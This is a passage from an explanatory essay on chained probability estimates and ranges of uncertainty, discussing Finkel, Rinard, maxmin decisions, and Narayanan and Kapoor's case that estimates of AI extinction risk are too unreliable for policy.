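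The risk researcher Adam Finkel defended cautious estimates in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989). He points out that critics exaggerate the compounding of caution when they multiply the chances that each input is too low. For three inputs set at their 95th percentiles, that method gives a 1 in 8,000 chance of an underestimate. But the product can be too low even if only one input is, and the correct chance is about 1 in 500 when the inputs are independent and lognormal. He adds that a cautious figure can be close to the mean when uncertainty is large. If each of three inputs could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the mean of their product is about four times its 95th percentile.

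Finkel also argues that no single summary figure is free of value judgements. Using the median treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, while using the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. Cautious inputs may also make up for routes of harm that an estimate omits. For example, people may absorb more of a chemical from tap water by breathing its vapour in the shower than by drinking it. A chain's high upper end might offset omitted routes to catastrophe, but only by luck, so an analyst who suspects such routes should add them explicitly.

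The official can keep maxmin even if she finds the 11.8% far-fetched. The figure comes from a credal set that allows all six steps to take their high values together. If she has evidence that at most three steps can be above 0.5, the upper end falls to 0.7³ × 0.5³, or 4.3%, and the highest price she would pay falls to 4.3 units. Her discomfort with the result is not such evidence, however, and a shared error could put all six steps near 0.7.

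### Rinard's objection to very wide ranges

Some defenders of ranges say that a person with no evidence about a claim should give it a probability range of 0 to 1. Susanna Rinard rejects this in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013) with an example of two urns, one that contains only green marbles and another about which you know nothing. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first. On the usual interpretation, every distribution in your set must then give green a higher probability for the first urn than for the second. No distribution can therefore give green a probability of 1 for the second urn, so the range for that draw cannot include 1.

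Excluding only the end points does not help. If a third urn has a million marbles, all green except one, you should also be more confident of drawing green from it than from the unknown urn. That rules out every probability of 0.999999 or more for the unknown urn. Rinard adds the problem of belief inertia: the range would stay the same even after four billion green marbles in a row.

A defender of the widest range can question whether being more confident in one event than another requires giving it a higher probability under every distribution. Someone who follows maxmin would always rather bet on green from the first urn than from the other, since the worst-case probability of winning is 1 for the first bet and 0 for the second. Her choices show the difference in confidence even though one distribution in her set treats the urns alike. This reply does not address inertia, which is the more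 serious problem for an analyst who expects to learn.

Neither argument affects a step with a range of 0.3 to 0.7, but Rinard raises another difficulty that does. Any exact end point seems arbitrary, because nothing in the evidence allows 0.3 but rules out 0.29. Multiplying the steps magnifies this arbitrariness. Widening all six ranges to 0.25–0.75 changes the total from 0.073–11.8% to 0.024–17.8%.

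She suggests a weaker reading, on which a range only excludes the values outside it and makes no claim about those inside. An analyst can then report deliberately generous ends without claiming too much. If one policy beats another throughout a generous range, it also does so throughout any narrower range inside it, so the comparison between cutting step two and cutting step five holds even if the range is too wide. Generous ranges are not safe to use with maxmin, which would treat the upper end as a real possibility and spend resources guarding against it.

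### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%.

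A good track record doesn't show whose estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never reports one below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that this person is worse than someone who reports the small probabilities correctly. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters.

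These arguments are strong objections to publishing a single figure, and they apply to most steps of the AI chains too. They are weaker objections to a range, which shows the disagreement. Even when the total is unreliable, some comparisons between policies can still be clear, as in the running example. But those comparisons need estimates of how much each policy would reduce the probability of a step, and for AI these estimates may be just as unreliable.

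Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Under their test, a decision-maker would pay at most 0.07 units for the safeguard, because it must be worth its price even at the lower end of the range. A commenter on their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high, and how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would increase a risk nobody can estimate.

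The essay answers the first question by appealing to legitimacy. It argues that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. This is a reason to favour inaction when the range leaves the choice open, but its strength depends on how much a policy restricts people. It has little force against a safeguard that only costs money, and people exposed to a risk they never accepted can make a similar complaint about inaction. The second question is harder to answer, because the claim that restrictions would increase the risk needs the same kind of evidence that the essay finds missing.

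### What a published chain should report

Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence. For a chained estimate, that explanation starts with the exact wording of each step, including its deadline and the earlier steps it assumes. The range from Hellman's chain, for example, depends on whether Kennedy's odds referred to any nuclear use or to full-scale war. The wording should also specify which policies the analyst assumes. Another commenter on the essay noted that the chance of an asteroid disaster looks tiny if we assume someone would deflect the asteroid, which is no reason to stop preparing to deflect it.

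For each range, the analyst should state what evidence it rests on and whether it is a strict limit, a confidence interval, the spread of a panel's answers or the middle part of a distribution. She should also say how the steps depend on each other, including whether every combination of values is allowed and which estimates could share an error. If the figures come from a survey, she should publish each person's full set of answers. Readers could see how much recombining the AI reviewers' answers widened the range only because the individual answers were public.

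The last item is the rule used to calculate the total, because different rules gave totals from 1.6% to 17.3% for the same survey answers on AI risk.

American guidance quoted by the National Academies calls for a range of plausible risk estimates, with central, upper and lower figures. Nichols and Zeckhauser would also want probabilities for the different values, because a bare range leaves policymakers to make scientific judgements they are not trained to make. An analyst can add a central figure to a strict range if she labels the assumptions behind it. For the running example, she could report 0.073% to 11.8%, with a mean of 1.6% if the probabilities are uniformly distributed and the errors unrelated, 2.9% if the steps share one unknown value, and 0.77% if she treats every N in "1 in N" as equally likely. An official considering the 1-unit safeguard could then see that the answer depends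 on which of these assumptions she accepts.
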